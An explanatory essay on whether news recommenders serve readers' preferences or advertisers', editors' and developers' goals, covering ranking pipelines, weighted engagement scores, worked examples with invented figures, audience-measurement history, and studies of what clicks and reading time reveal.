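# Do news recommenders follow readers' preferences, or the goals of advertisers, editors and developers?

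## How does a news recommender choose what to show?

A news recommender is a program that selects and orders news items for a reader. Newspapers use them to arrange parts of their front pages and to list further stories beside an article. News apps and social networks use them to compose feeds that differ from person to person. The earliest recommenders date from the mid-1990s; before then, human editors selected the news. In the manifesto of a workshop for computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists, Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) describe recommenders as extensions of the traditional editorial task and note that editors now routinely consult them.

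Companies that run news recommenders tend to present them as a service to readers. Google, for example, says that personalisation helps Google News to "quickly and easily show you stories that interest you". The order of stories also affects a company's advertising income and can reflect editors' views of what the public ought to know, and developers judge their work by the figures it produces. These goals may agree with what readers want or pull the ranking away from it. To tell which has happened, we need to know where in the process each goal affects the ranking.

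News is harder to recommend than films or products. A film stays in the catalogue for years, but *News Recommender System* (Raza and Ding, 2020) puts the life of a news story at minutes, hours or at most a few days, with thousands of new items arriving in an hour. Many readers never log in, and they spend an average of 43 seconds on a story of under 250 words. A story may be out of date before enough people have opened it to show who likes it.

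### Publishers, aggregators and social feeds

A publisher's own recommender selects from the publisher's own journalism, and editors can keep some control over it. At Aftenposten, a leading Norwegian newspaper, for example, editors place the first four articles on the front page by hand, along with three or four more at varying positions, according to *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025). A program selects most of the rest. Journalists and data scientists write the placement rules together, and the editors can override them.

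News aggregators such as Google News and Apple News gather stories from many outlets. Some sections of Google News cover the same subjects for everyone who shares a language and region. Others, such as "For you", choose stories based on the interests a reader has set and the reader's past activity on Google services and YouTube. Google lists relevance, prominence, authoritativeness and freshness among its ranking factors, and says it does not accept payment for a better position. Apple describes its service as "curated by editors and personalized for you". It personalizes the selection using the stories someone reads, saves or shares, and the topics and channels they follow.

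In a social feed, news competes with family photographs, jokes and quarrels for space on the screen. A newspaper article may reach a Facebook user because the user follows the newspaper's page or because a friend shared the link. It may also come through a separate program, described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, that suggests public posts from elsewhere on the network. The platform ranks the article but did not commission it, and the publisher has no say in the ranking.

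### From a pool of stories to a page

Large recommenders work in stages because careful predictions for every item would take too much computing time. The first stage gathers candidates. At Aftenposten, editors decide which articles are eligible at any moment, under house rules that require, for instance, a minimum number of opinion pieces. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, a program collects posts from a user's friends, pages and groups, leaves out those flagged for breaking the rules, and runs a lightweight model to keep about 500.

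X, formerly Twitter, draws candidate posts for its "For You" feed both from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network, according to the description it released with the feed's code (X, 2026). To search the rest of the network, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the program picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Before the remaining posts are scored, filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts containing words the user has muted.

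The program then predicts how the reader would react to each remaining candidate. Developers use the word "engagement" for the reactions they measure, such as clicking, lingering, liking, replying and sharing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that companies settled on engagement because they can see immediately whether a user clicks on an item. A firm may care about revenue or about users who keep coming back, but neither goal is much help in choosing one post for one person at one moment. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable substitute for something that is hard to measure. X predicts fifteen actions, including unwelcome ones such as blocking or reporting the author. Facebook's predictions include whether the user will follow a link to an outside website and how long the user will stay there, which bears directly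 on journalism.

Most of these predictions come from two families of methods. One is content-based filtering, which recommends stories that resemble what the reader has opened before. The program describes each story by features such as its section, topic and wording, builds a profile of the reader from the features of past reading, and scores new stories by how well they fit that profile. Someone who has read three articles on council finances will be shown a fourth. Because the method needs only a story's text to describe it, it can recommend an article published a minute ago. Raza and Ding found it to be the most common approach in the research literature. It works poorly for anonymous and passing visitors, who have no profile, and it can match words but miss their meaning. Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh (2026) add in *Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design* that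 it tends to deliver more of the same.

Collaborative filtering recommends a story to a reader if people with similar past clicks have opened it, regardless of what the story is about. Aftenposten uses a version called matrix factorisation. It starts from a table with a row for each reader and a column for each article, in which most cells are empty because nobody reads more than a fraction of what appears. The program looks for a short list of numbers for each reader and each article, such that multiplying a reader's list by an article's list term by term and adding the products roughly matches the known cells. It then estimates the empty cells with the same calculation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives the example of videos that are funny, informative or both. From viewers' reactions alone, the method can recover these two qualities and each viewer's taste for them, though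 it doesn't label the qualities. The method needs a history of clicks. Aftenposten retrains its model every three hours on data from the past 21 days and leaves out articles with fewer than 100 clicks.

Many recommenders combine these methods, and they often also take into account how popular an article is, as a "most read" box does. The division into stages is also becoming less strict. *GR-LLMs* (2025), a survey of recommenders built on large language models, describes some companies that use these models within single stages and others that use one model for the whole process.

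Whatever the method, the predictions have to become a single number before the program can sort by it. The usual way is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability that this reader will react to this story in a certain way, such as opening or sharing it. Each w is a weight that sets how much that reaction counts. Reactions that suggest annoyance can have negative weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which analyses Twitter's 2023 code, points out that estimating the probabilities is a forecasting task, while setting the weights is a judgement made by the platform. Observing readers can show whether a forecast was right, but not whether a reply is "really" worth 27 likes, the ratio in that code.

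The sum also includes terms that are not predictions about the reader. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They write that the core of a ranking formula is typically a sum of engagement predictions, but the full version often has hundreds more terms. *Recommended Selves* (2026) gives the example of the estimated chance that an item is clickbait or low-quality news. At Aftenposten, the score is a weighted average of four parts: an article's recent clicks, its recency, its click rate on the front page, and a personal score from collaborative filtering, which accounts for 20 per cent. The recency part also includes the article's news value, a number journalists enter to rate its importance when they publish the article.

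After scoring the items, a recommender applies rules to the list as a whole. If someone often reads one columnist, every piece by that columnist will score well, and a list sorted only by score could contain little else. X therefore lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, and Facebook avoids showing several videos in a row. X also makes a final check for spam and violent material.

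The program then places the items on the page, around any slots that editors have filled and together with the advertisements. Position matters because people tend to give more attention to items near the top, and many never reach the bottom. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30 per cent of the posts in their feeds. Exposure means what a reader is shown, as distinct from what the reader opens or reads. Aftenposten counts an article as seen once it has been in the visible area of the screen. Recommenders control exposure directly and affect reading only through it.

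### Three meanings of "preference"

The claim that a recommender gives people what they want can mean at least three things. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from behaviour. The idea comes from economics, where, as *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) recounts, choosing one option over another counts as evidence of preferring it. When a reader opens the celebrity story and passes over the council story, a recommender that learns from clicks treats the celebrity story as the preferred one. (What clicks really say about a reader is a question with its own body of evidence.)

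A stated preference is one the reader reports in a survey, on a settings page or in a written instruction. It can differ from the reader's revealed preference, as *Compass* (2026) notes of social media users. Stated preferences can also enter the scoring formula. Cunningham and colleagues report on a workshop where five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about single items, with questions such as whether a post was worth the reader's time. Because only a few people answer, companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered.

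A reflective preference is what the reader would endorse after thinking it over. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used …*, use the term "considered preferences" for the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Revealed preferences are choices among whatever options a person noticed. Nobody can log a reflective preference, since it concerns what a person would choose under conditions that may never occur. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, treat stated preferences as proxies for it. This is a reasonable working method, but stated and reflective preferences can differ. For example, a commuter might open gossip stories every morning, say in a survey that there should be fewer of them,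 and decide on reflection that a little gossip on the train does no harm.

### Three stories, four rankings

An invented example shows how much depends on the formula. A news site has three stories for the same group of readers: an investigation into the local council (A), a quarrel between celebrities (B) and a storm warning (C). Suppose that the site's predictions are accurate and that the figures are these:

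| Story | Chance of opening | Share of openers satisfied afterwards | Advertising income per opening | News value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: council investigation | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.5 cents | 0.9 |
| B: celebrity quarrel | 0.10 | 0.3 | 1.5 cents | 0.1 |
| C: storm warning | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.2 cents | 0.8 |

Four simple formulas give four different orders:

| Formula | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
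| Clicks alone | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.060 | B, C, A |
| Clicks × satisfaction | 0.028 | 0.030 | 0.048 | C, B, A |
| Clicks × income | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.012 | B, A, C |
| Clicks + 0.1 × news value | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.140 | C, A, B |

All four formulas are cases of the weighted sum. Multiplying clicks by satisfaction gives the chance that a reader will open the story and be glad of it, which is another predicted outcome. Multiplying by income makes the weight on a click depend on what the click earns, so the score becomes the expected income, in cents, from showing the story once. *TwERC* (2023), a paper on Twitter's system for ranking advertisements, describes a similar score that combines the likelihood of engagement with the advertiser's bid. The last formula adds a term unrelated to the reader's behaviour.

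The storm warning ranks first under two of the formulas and last under another, even though the readers' habits and satisfactions are the same each time. The size of a weight matters as much as its presence. If the editors' news value had a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the order would be B, C, A, the same as with clicks alone. The site could then truthfully advertise that its ranking takes account of journalistic importance, without having changed what readers see. With any weight above 0.2, the council investigation would rank first.

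### When does another goal outweigh readers' preferences?

A recommender can serve several parties at once, so finding an advertiser's or editor's goal in its formula does little to show that the goal outweighs readers' preferences. A more useful test is whether removing that goal would move the ranking closer to what readers want.

The test requires a measure of how close two rankings are. One simple measure is the number of pairs of stories that the two rankings put in opposite orders. Three stories make three pairs, so the number runs from 0 for identical rankings to 3 for a complete reversal. The test also requires a ranking that represents what readers want, and the example has more than one candidate. The next table compares each candidate with the ranking by clicks alone and with the rankings that add income or news value to clicks.

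| Measure of what readers want | Order it implies | Pairs reversed: clicks alone | Pairs reversed: with income | Pairs reversed: with news value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening | B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of opening and being satisfied | C, B, A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Satisfaction among those who open | C, A, B | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Advertising income fails the test because removing it brings the ranking one pair closer to what readers want in every row. In this example, we can therefore say that the advertisers' goal outweighs readers' preferences without first settling what those preferences are. This result depends on the invented figures, in which the celebrity story earns the most and satisfies readers the least. If the storm warning had earned the most, income could have moved the ranking closer to what readers want.

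The editors' term, news value, is different because whether it serves readers or overrides them depends on how their wishes are measured. Judged by clicks, it overrides readers more than advertising does. By the measure in the middle row, removing it doesn't change the count, but keeping it puts the right story at the top, where most people would see it. If readers want the stories that satisfy the people who open them, the editors' ranking matches their wishes exactly, and removing news value would make the match worse.

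None of the three measures is neutral. The chance of opening a story depends on its headline, since readers have not yet seen the text. Satisfaction among those who open a story leaves out everyone else, and may favour a story that pleases only a few enthusiasts. The combined measure favours stories with wide appeal, and still relies on what people report straight after reading, which they may not endorse later. Researchers and companies disagree about which kind of preference should count, and a finding that some other goal has outweighed readers' preferences is only as reliable as the measure of those preferences.

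The test is easy to apply to a term in a ranking formula, but a goal can also affect which candidates are considered, which rules are applied after scoring, and which version of a recommender is adopted. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the quantities in a ranking formula from those used to decide whether to launch a new feature, the targets a company uses to judge its teams over six to twelve months, and headline goals such as revenue or daily users. A company might try twenty formulas and adopt the one that brings in the most money, even if that formula has no term for revenue.

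## Is the audience that a recommender measures the same as its actual readers?

A news site knows its readers only through its staff's beliefs about them and records such as clicks and survey answers. Media researchers therefore distinguish the actual audience, the people who read for their own reasons and have their own habits and circumstances, from the construed audience, the picture of those people that an institution or an algorithm builds from its data and categories. Zamith (2018), in *Quantified Audiences in News Production*, warns that this picture may be wrong about how many readers there are, who they are, what interests them and what they need to know. Editors and recommenders can act only on the picture, so a ranking can match it perfectly and still fail to give readers what they want.

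### How ratings gave television an audience

The best-known version of this argument concerns television. The media scholar Ien Ang makes it in *Desperately Seeking the Audience* (1991) and in *Stalking the wild viewer* (1991), an article taken largely from that book. She begins with the fact that broadcasters depend on people who watch at home, out of sight, and can switch off whenever they like. Yet broadcasters need some way of saying who is watching in order to plan programmes and charge for advertising.

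For decades, ratings firms measured television audiences with diaries and meters. Some sample households wrote down what they watched and posted the diary to the firm at the end of the week. Others had a meter attached to the television that recorded, minute by minute, whether the set was on and which channel it was showing. The firms used these records to estimate the size and make-up of each programme's audience.

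Ang calls the audience in these figures a "taxonomic collective", meaning people who form a group only because they share one characteristic, in this case watching television. This group is very useful to the industry because a broadcaster can divide it into segments, follow its trends and sell it. Ang quotes Brandon Tartikoff, then head of entertainment at the American network NBC, who would pay to see the film *Amadeus* but would not buy it for the network. He expected it to attract 22 per cent of the people watching television at the time, and wanted at least 30.

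Measuring what people did in front of their sets was harder. They talked over the programme, went to the kitchen during the commercials or left the set on with nobody watching, and the meter recorded only that the television was on. In the 1980s many also began to record programmes, skip the advertisements and switch between cable channels. The industry wanted more detailed measurements. The "people meter", which reached the United States in 1987, gave each member of a household a button to press when they started and stopped watching. Because people forget to press buttons, the ratings firm Nielsen planned a version that would recognise faces, check whether they were turned towards the screen and record strangers as visitors.

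Ang argues that this pursuit defeated itself. The industry could no longer assume that someone was watching whenever a television was on, or that people who watched a programme also watched the advertisements in it. As firms measured viewing more closely, they became less sure of what it was. But firms can become less confident without their measurements becoming less accurate. A firm that discovers how many televisions are playing to empty rooms knows more than it did before.

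The ratings firms' figures record things that real people did, and Ang describes them as neither "false" nor "untrue". Ang objects that the way the firms measure viewing emphasizes some features of it and leaves out others, and that the industry has little reason to mind as long as the figures serve its purposes.

*Inside television audience measurement* (Bourdon and Méadel, 2011) examines how Médiamétrie, the company that measures television audiences in France, decides who counts as a viewer. Its people meters count anyone who is in a room at home where a television is on. This includes someone who has to sit quietly while the head of the household watches the news, but excludes a crowd watching a football match in a café. Children press their own button on the meter from the age of four. Bourdon and Méadel attribute this age limit more to a bargain among the companies involved than to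 psychological research on children.

### An audience that can be sold

These companies include advertisers. *Ratings and Audience Measurement* (Napoli, 2011) traces the idea of the audience as a commodity to Dallas Smythe in 1977. On this view, a commercial channel sells its audience to advertisers. Smythe compared the programmes to a free lunch that brings people in. In 1984, Eileen Meehan narrowed the claim, arguing that channels sell ratings, so only viewers who contribute to the ratings matter to them.

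*Audiencemaking* (Ettema and Whitney, 1994) uses a wider term, the "institutionally effective audience", for the audience in a form that has economic value or social meaning within the media system. Examples include an advertiser's target group and the public whose interests a regulator is supposed to protect. A newspaper that relies on subscriptions also has one, probably divided into readers who are likely to renew and readers who are likely to cancel.

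The way an audience is measured can change when it stops being useful. Small cable channels had audiences too small for ratings panels to measure well, and Napoli describes how some of them began to offer advertisers data on engagement instead. *Toward a Model of Audience Evolution* (Napoli, 2008) argues that media industries revise their idea of the audience to keep the market in audiences working. Engagement, which recommenders now try to predict, has therefore been used to sell audiences to advertisers. That history helps explain why companies collect the data, but it doesn't show that the data are wrong, since advertisers who pay by the viewer have a good reason to want a correct count.

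### The reader in the newsroom's mind

Journalists had ideas about their audiences long before they had much data on them. In a study of two American television news programmes and two news magazines, published in 1979, the sociologist Herbert Gans found that journalists knew little about their audience and rejected feedback from it, though he had expected them to take it into account. They assumed that what interested them would interest everyone else. Anderson (2011), in *Deliberative, Agonistic, and Algorithmic Audiences*, compares this with a 2005 remark by the journalism analyst Steve Outing that editors of newspaper websites now "know for a fact" which subjects draw the most readers.

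Knowing which stories draw readers seems to have little effect on how reporters picture those readers. For *The Audience in the Mind's Eye* (Tow Center for Digital Journalism, published in Columbia Journalism Review, 2019), James G. Robinson, who had spent years on analytics projects in the New York Times newsroom, interviewed reporters who covered education in New York City. Research from the print era had found that journalists based their picture of readers on colleagues, sources, friends and family, and the typical reader of their own publication. The reporters Robinson interviewed were more open to hearing from readers than their predecessors had been, but they imagined them in much the same way. Robinson argues that this is because analytical tools describe numbers rather than people, while reporters form their picture from people close to them. A case study of one subject in one city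 can't show that this holds everywhere, but it does show that reporters in a newsroom with plenty of data can still write for an imagined audience that owes little to the data.

Anderson examines what newsrooms mean when they promise to respond to their audience, and distinguishes several audiences they might have in mind. The American "public journalism" movement, which peaked in the 1990s, imagined a deliberative audience of citizens who work out their views in conversation. The *Philadelphia Inquirer*, for example, held a series of public forums for the 1996 election. Indymedia, a network of activist websites that began at the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, imagined an agonistic audience of committed partisans who would report on their own struggles and use the reports to advance their cause.

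Anderson's example of an algorithmic audience is Demand Media, a company that produced about 4,000 articles and video clips a day. An algorithm chose the subjects based on what people were searching for, what advertisers would pay to appear beside the answers and what competitors had already published. A writer for *Wired* called the result "a database of human needs", and Anderson adds that these were specifically profitable needs.

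These are simplified types, and Anderson calls the discussion of the algorithmic one speculative. Demand Media also differed from a recommender in that it commissioned new articles rather than ranking existing ones. But a recommender that works from clicks treats readers in a similar way, as separate individuals whose wants can be read from the data. Suppose a town holds a meeting about closing a school, and the people who attend come away wanting to know how the council worked out its figures, though none of them had looked for such a story before. An editor who was in the hall could commission one that evening, but a program that adds up individual clicks would have no evidence of their interest until the story existed and some of them had opened it.

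Fisher and Mehozay (2019), in *How algorithms see their audience*, describe a fundamental change in how media companies understand people. In the age of mass media, companies combined social theory with empirical research to assign each person to a social category. A newspaper might have expected a retired teacher in a suburb to care about pensions. Algorithms start from behavioural data and define people by what they do, without needing a theory of the self. If the teacher reads about motor racing, the program recommends motor racing. Fisher and Mehozay conclude that algorithms give media companies a different view of the audience, but not a more accurate one.

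### One reader as a list of numbers

A recommender usually represents a reader as a vector, a list of numbers that it matches against each article. In an invented example, a news site sorts its stories under local politics, football, celebrities and weather. Over three weeks, a reader opens ten stories about local politics, six about football, four about celebrities and none about the weather. Dividing each count by the total of twenty gives the vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0).

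The program describes each new article in the same way. A report on the council's plans for the football ground is half politics and half football, or (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The program multiplies these numbers term by term with the reader's vector and adds the results, which gives a score of 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. A storm warning, (0, 0, 0, 1), scores zero. Working recommenders generally use longer vectors.

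The vector doesn't show why the reader clicked. The ten political stories could come from someone with a lasting interest in the council, or from someone whose neighbour wants to build flats next door and who will lose interest once the council has decided. Two people may also share a tablet, in which case the vector averages a politics reader and a football reader and describes mixed tastes that neither has. Napoli notes a similar limit in web server logs, which basically count computers. The celebrity stories may all date from evenings when the reader was too tired for anything else. The zero for weather may mean that the reader isn't interested in it, that the past three weeks were dry, or that the reader uses a weather app instead.

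More data can fill some of these gaps. A company such as Google can add activity from outside its news service, and any site can learn that a certain reader opens celebrity stories mainly at night. But the site would still have to guess from the time that the reader is tired. Zamith points out that analytics systems capture selected kinds of behaviour, so anyone studying beliefs and attitudes has to infer them. These systems record far more detail than the reader surveys of earlier decades, yet they often reveal less about what people think, because surveys let researchers ask readers directly.

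### How could one picture be more accurate than another?

All this makes the vector incomplete, but not necessarily false. Every description of a person is a construct that leaves things out, including a doctor's notes, a friend's account and the person's own. If that were enough to discredit a description, it would discredit all of them equally, and there would be no reason to prefer an editor's hunch or a sociologist's interviews to a history of clicks. We should judge a description by whether it is right about what it covers, and there are several ways to check.

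The simplest way to test an audience measurement is to compare it with what people actually did. When Médiamétrie introduced its people meters, it telephoned members of its panel to see whether they had pressed the right buttons. A former scientific director told Bourdon and Méadel that about 2.5 per cent of the panel had forgotten to declare that they were there, and another 2.5 per cent had forgotten to declare that they had left. Errors of that size, in opposite directions, would roughly cancel out in the total. Médiamétrie could have defined a viewer differently, but once it had chosen a definition, how often the meters were wrong was a matter of fact. Bourdon and Méadel judge that ratings are at best a "decent approximation" of viewing as the industry defines it at a given time.

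Sometimes one way of measuring an audience is clearly better than another for a given purpose. Napoli gives the example of a ratings firm that tracked the web use of a panel of 4,000 Australians. Because there are millions of websites, the panel would miss many of them, and the firm would report an audience of zero for sites that other Australians were visiting. A site's own server log records those visits, so it measures the site's traffic more accurately, though it contains much less about the visitors' age or income.

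Other disagreements are harder to settle. When American ratings firms replaced paper diaries with electronic meters in local television and radio, the measured audience of some stations serving minorities fell sharply. Napoli reports a continuing dispute over whether the meters had corrected inflated figures or the new samples included too few people from minorities. This mattered to viewers and listeners because stations drop programmes that seem to have no audience. Newsrooms face a milder version of the problem. Zamith observes that two analytics systems often give different figures for the same thing and may define "engagement" differently. Both figures could then be correct under their own definitions.

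The natural way to test a recommender is to see how well it predicts what readers open. A researcher can hide the last week of each reader's clicks, forecast them from the earlier ones, and compare the forecasts with somebody else's guesses. People who trust the data can reasonably reply to Ang, and to Fisher and Mehozay, that the alternative to a recommender's picture of the audience has always been another picture, usually an editor's, and never the actual audience. Gans and Robinson both found that journalists build their picture largely from themselves and the people around them. Editors also often choose different stories from the ones readers choose.

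Data on individual readers can also make predictions more accurate. Suppose that 100 readers each open one of two stories, and that 60 choose the council and 40 choose football. An editor who knows only these totals can do no better than guess "council" every time, and will be right for 60 readers. A recommender that uses each reader's history and guesses correctly for three in four will be right for 75, even without data on why they chose a story. If the histories are short or out of date and the recommender is right only half the time, the editor is more accurate. Which of them is more accurate can therefore vary from site to site, and between regular readers and passing visitors.

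Prediction is a flawed test, however, because the recommender largely controls what readers see. If it gives the storm warning a score of zero and never shows it, the reader will never open it, and the prediction will look correct. A site can address this by showing some readers a random selection of stories and comparing its predictions with what they open. Even then, the test only measures revealed preferences. The recommender may correctly predict that the tired reader will open another celebrity story tonight, but that reader may still wish for something else.

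Another test is to ask readers whether they recognise themselves in their profiles. A description like "interested in current affairs" would fit almost anyone, so it would be better to show people their own profile beside a stranger's and ask which is theirs. Picking the right one confirms that the profile captures something distinctive. Someone who rejects their own profile may have found a mistake, or may not want to be known for reading about celebrities. Because recognition depends on how people see themselves, readers could reject a profile that predicts their behaviour well, or recognise one that predicts it badly.

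Fisher and Mehozay's conclusion is therefore right about some comparisons and wrong about others. If a survey helps to explain why parents follow news about schools, and click histories identify the parents who will open tomorrow's story, both can be accurate. But a category such as "parent" also implies a prediction about who will open the story, and one method can predict that better than the other. The algorithm will often do better when readers have long click histories. Still, a site could predict clicks well for years without knowing whether its most regular reader of council news is interested in local politics or worried about flats planned next door. To find out, it would have to ask the reader, or see whether they kept reading council news after the planning decision.

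## What do clicks and reading time reveal about readers' preferences?

Most recommenders learn from readers' behaviour because it is plentiful, easy to collect and takes no extra effort from readers. Someone who opens eight stories leaves eight records, but few people would stop to rate all eight. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming*, note that ratings are hard to collect and can be biased. Commercial systems therefore rely on clicks and dwell time, the time a reader spends on an item after opening it.

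Developers who infer a preference from a click must assume that the reader noticed the other stories and could tell from the headline what the clicked story contained. Both assumptions are unreliable on a busy news page.

### Position and the choice on offer

Stories near the top of a page get more clicks partly because more people see them. Suppose a news site puts a council investigation at the top of its page, where 900 people see it and 72 open it. Lower down, 300 people see a storm warning and 36 open it. The investigation gets twice as many clicks, but only 8 per cent of the people who saw it opened it, compared with 12 per cent for the storm warning. A recommender that learns from total clicks will keep the investigation at the top, where it will continue to get more clicks.

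Readers tend to click more on stories placed higher on a page, which researchers call position bias. Dividing a story's clicks by the number of people who saw it corrects part of this bias, but readers may also take a high position as a sign that a story is important. To measure the effect of position, a site can show the same story in different positions to readers chosen at random. When an editor puts an investigation at the top, it gets more clicks, and without some correction the recommender counts the editor's decision as readers' preference.

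A click also depends on what else is on the screen. If a reader opens a story about a celebrity quarrel when the only alternatives are a football transfer and a recipe, the click doesn't show that they prefer the quarrel to a council investigation they weren't offered.

### Why people open some stories and skip others

For *What clicks actually mean* (2018), Tim Groot Kormelink and Irene Costera Meijer of VU University Amsterdam watched 56 people browse the news and asked what clicking and not clicking meant to them. According to the American Press Institute's summary of the study, *Why we click on news stories*, participants chose a site and device and said what they were thinking as they browsed, in interviews of 20 to 40 minutes.

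The researchers identified 30 considerations and sorted them into cognitive, affective and pragmatic ones. Some people opened a story because it affected their lives or would give them something to talk about. Others half remembered a name in the headline and wanted to place it. An article about an anti-gay law in Uganda irritated some people, and they clicked on it. Participants also judged nearness differently, as one thought of an event 15 miles away as local and another did not.

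People also skipped stories on subjects that interested them. Sometimes they had already learned what they needed from the headline. Other stories seemed to require background knowledge or were too long to read on the way to work. A few participants avoided videos to save time and mobile data, and some skipped a story because it looked too disheartening. Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer conclude that a lack of clicks does not measure a lack of interest.

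A recommender that learns from clicks alone puts informative headlines at a disadvantage. "Heavy rain from six, last trains at eight" gives a commuter the essential facts, so they may not click. With "What forecasters expect tonight", they have to open the article to get those facts. The recommender will favour the vague headline, although the informative one served the commuter better.

Some readers know that they give in to curiosity when they click. In *A User Perspective on Time Spent*, a later paper by the same researchers, 25-year-old Danny "couldn't care less" about a New Year's Day dive but clicks if the picture shows a woman. Joe, 26, opens sensational stories to find out what the headline means. However, Le and Lee, at Pennsylvania State University, point to studies in which people did not reliably click more on headlines that automated classifiers had labelled as clickbait.

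How long someone has been reading also affects whether they read an article. Norah, another participant in *A User Perspective on Time Spent*, loved astronomy but skipped a newspaper article about dark matter because she could take in no more by the time she reached it. Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer expect this to matter most in print and on Facebook, where readers have less control over the order of stories. On a news site, people can open their favourite stories first and stop when they have had enough.

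These studies are small and rely partly on people's own explanations, so they can show which reasons exist but not how common each one is. If only one click in fifty came from irritation, developers could safely ignore the problem.

### Do people like what they click on?

To measure part of the problem, Lu and colleagues took 500 stories from the logs of Sogou NewsFeed, a Chinese service, and asked three experts to label each one as high or low quality. The experts considered whether a story was credible, worthwhile and clearly written, and whether the headline fitted the content. Then 32 people browsed lists of 15 stories on a mobile device. The researchers arranged the lists so that high- and low-quality stories appeared equally often in each position.

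After clicking on a story but before seeing it, participants rated how much they expected to like it. They rated it again after reading it, and once more after finishing the list. Participants opened 36 per cent of the low-quality stories they were shown (209 of 576) and 31 per cent of the high-quality ones (422 of 1,344). Yet they gave the low-quality stories lower ratings, by about a third of a standard deviation before reading and about three quarters of one afterwards. The difference was largest among people with a strong interest in the topic.

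Lu and colleagues attribute the extra clicks partly to more persuasive headlines. A gap of five percentage points among 32 people is small, and participants who have to answer a question after every click may not behave as they normally would. Still, position can't explain the result, and a ranking based on these clicks would have favoured the stories that people enjoyed less.

A recommender could also keep people clicking without making them more satisfied. Kasangu, Starke and Trattner (2025), in *More of the Same?*, had 166 people save articles that interested them and invited them back 48 hours later. Half then received a feed in which about 70 per cent of the articles resembled their earlier choices, while the others received one in which 30 per cent did. Average clicks fell less in the closely matched feed, from 5.85 to 5.51, but people who saw it were no more satisfied with their choices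 and did not rate the recommendations more highly.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Participants had to save at least five articles before they could continue, which probably left little room for clicks to fall. The satisfaction questions were about articles participants had picked themselves, which most people will say they like whatever else was in the feed.

### What reading time adds

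Developers use dwell time to filter out mistaken clicks. *Time Matters* (2024) examines a day of clicks on MSN News in July 2023 and finds that the most common dwell time was zero, which it treats as a sign of accidental or mistaken clicks. About 89 per cent of clicks led to visits of more than five seconds. *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation* (2022) describes a similar approach at WeChat Top Stories, a feed with millions of users in China. Its developers count a click as a "valid read" only if the visit is long enough for the reader to have learned something. They also assume that each extra second adds less value after a certain point.

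Readers' preferences can look different when measured by reading time instead of clicks. *A User Perspective on Time Spent* cites Swedish research in which news about public affairs made up 9 per cent of page views but 20 per cent of reading time. An editor might conclude from the page views that the public has little interest in serious news, but might commission more of it after seeing the reading time.

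Reading time is also an imperfect measure, because a story can satisfy a reader in seconds if it reports an election result or consists mainly of photographs. *Analysis of User Dwell Time by Category in News Application* (2019) reviewed news pages with very short visits and estimated that about two thirds would probably have satisfied the reader. That estimate is one person's judgment, and the readers might have disagreed.

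Skilled readers are often quick, so short visits can be misleading. Ferdinand, a reader in *A User Perspective on Time Spent*, needed about ten seconds to decide that a long article was worth reading and save it to another app, so the original site would have recorded a very short visit. Fiona reads the beginning and end of an article before deciding whether to read the middle. Long visits can be just as misleading. Myra kept articles open in browser tabs for up to two weeks without reading them. Melanie scrolled through a story while watching a television series, so even a system that counts only active scrolling would have recorded her as engaged.

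A threshold of a few seconds therefore removes many mistaken clicks with fairly little downside. Higher thresholds risk excluding satisfied readers. Search researchers have typically counted a visit of 30 seconds or more as a satisfied click, but that would miss someone who learns all they wanted from a short news story in 20 seconds. On average, reading time can still help identify low-quality stories. Lu and colleagues found that people left such stories sooner and read less of them, so a recommender could use reading time to correct for persuasive headlines.

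### Declared interests, recommendations and clicks in one app

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared readers' declared interests, the stories a recommender listed for them and the stories they opened, three signals that developers often treat as evidence of the same thing. It used a mobile news app's logs from January to June 2026, which covered 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. The app asked people to set their interests when they joined and let them change these later.

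For 77 per cent of the 698 users with both a profile and usable clicks, the category they opened most was among their declared interests. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because popular categories attract many declared interests and many clicks. When Park shuffled the lists of interests among users, 62 per cent still matched. When Park instead drew random lists of the same length, weighting each category by how often users chose it, 55 per cent matched. Declared interests therefore predict clicks better than chance, by 15 or 22 percentage points depending on the comparison.

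The agreement was weaker for each user's three most-opened categories. Park measured it with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of categories that two lists share by the number that appear on either list:

J = (categories on both lists) ÷ (categories on at least one list)

Suppose a reader declares an interest in politics, sport and business, but mostly opens stories about politics, crime and celebrities. Only one of the five categories is on both lists, so the index is 0.2. The index ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The mean in the app was 0.23, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 by chance.

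A score can be low even when people follow their declared interests. Someone who declares ten interests and mostly opens stories from three of them scores only 0.3. Short click histories also lower the score, because a person with one click can have only one top category. Among users with at least ten clicks, the mean rose to 0.31. Park had only the current version of each profile, so some users may have changed their declared interests after clicking.

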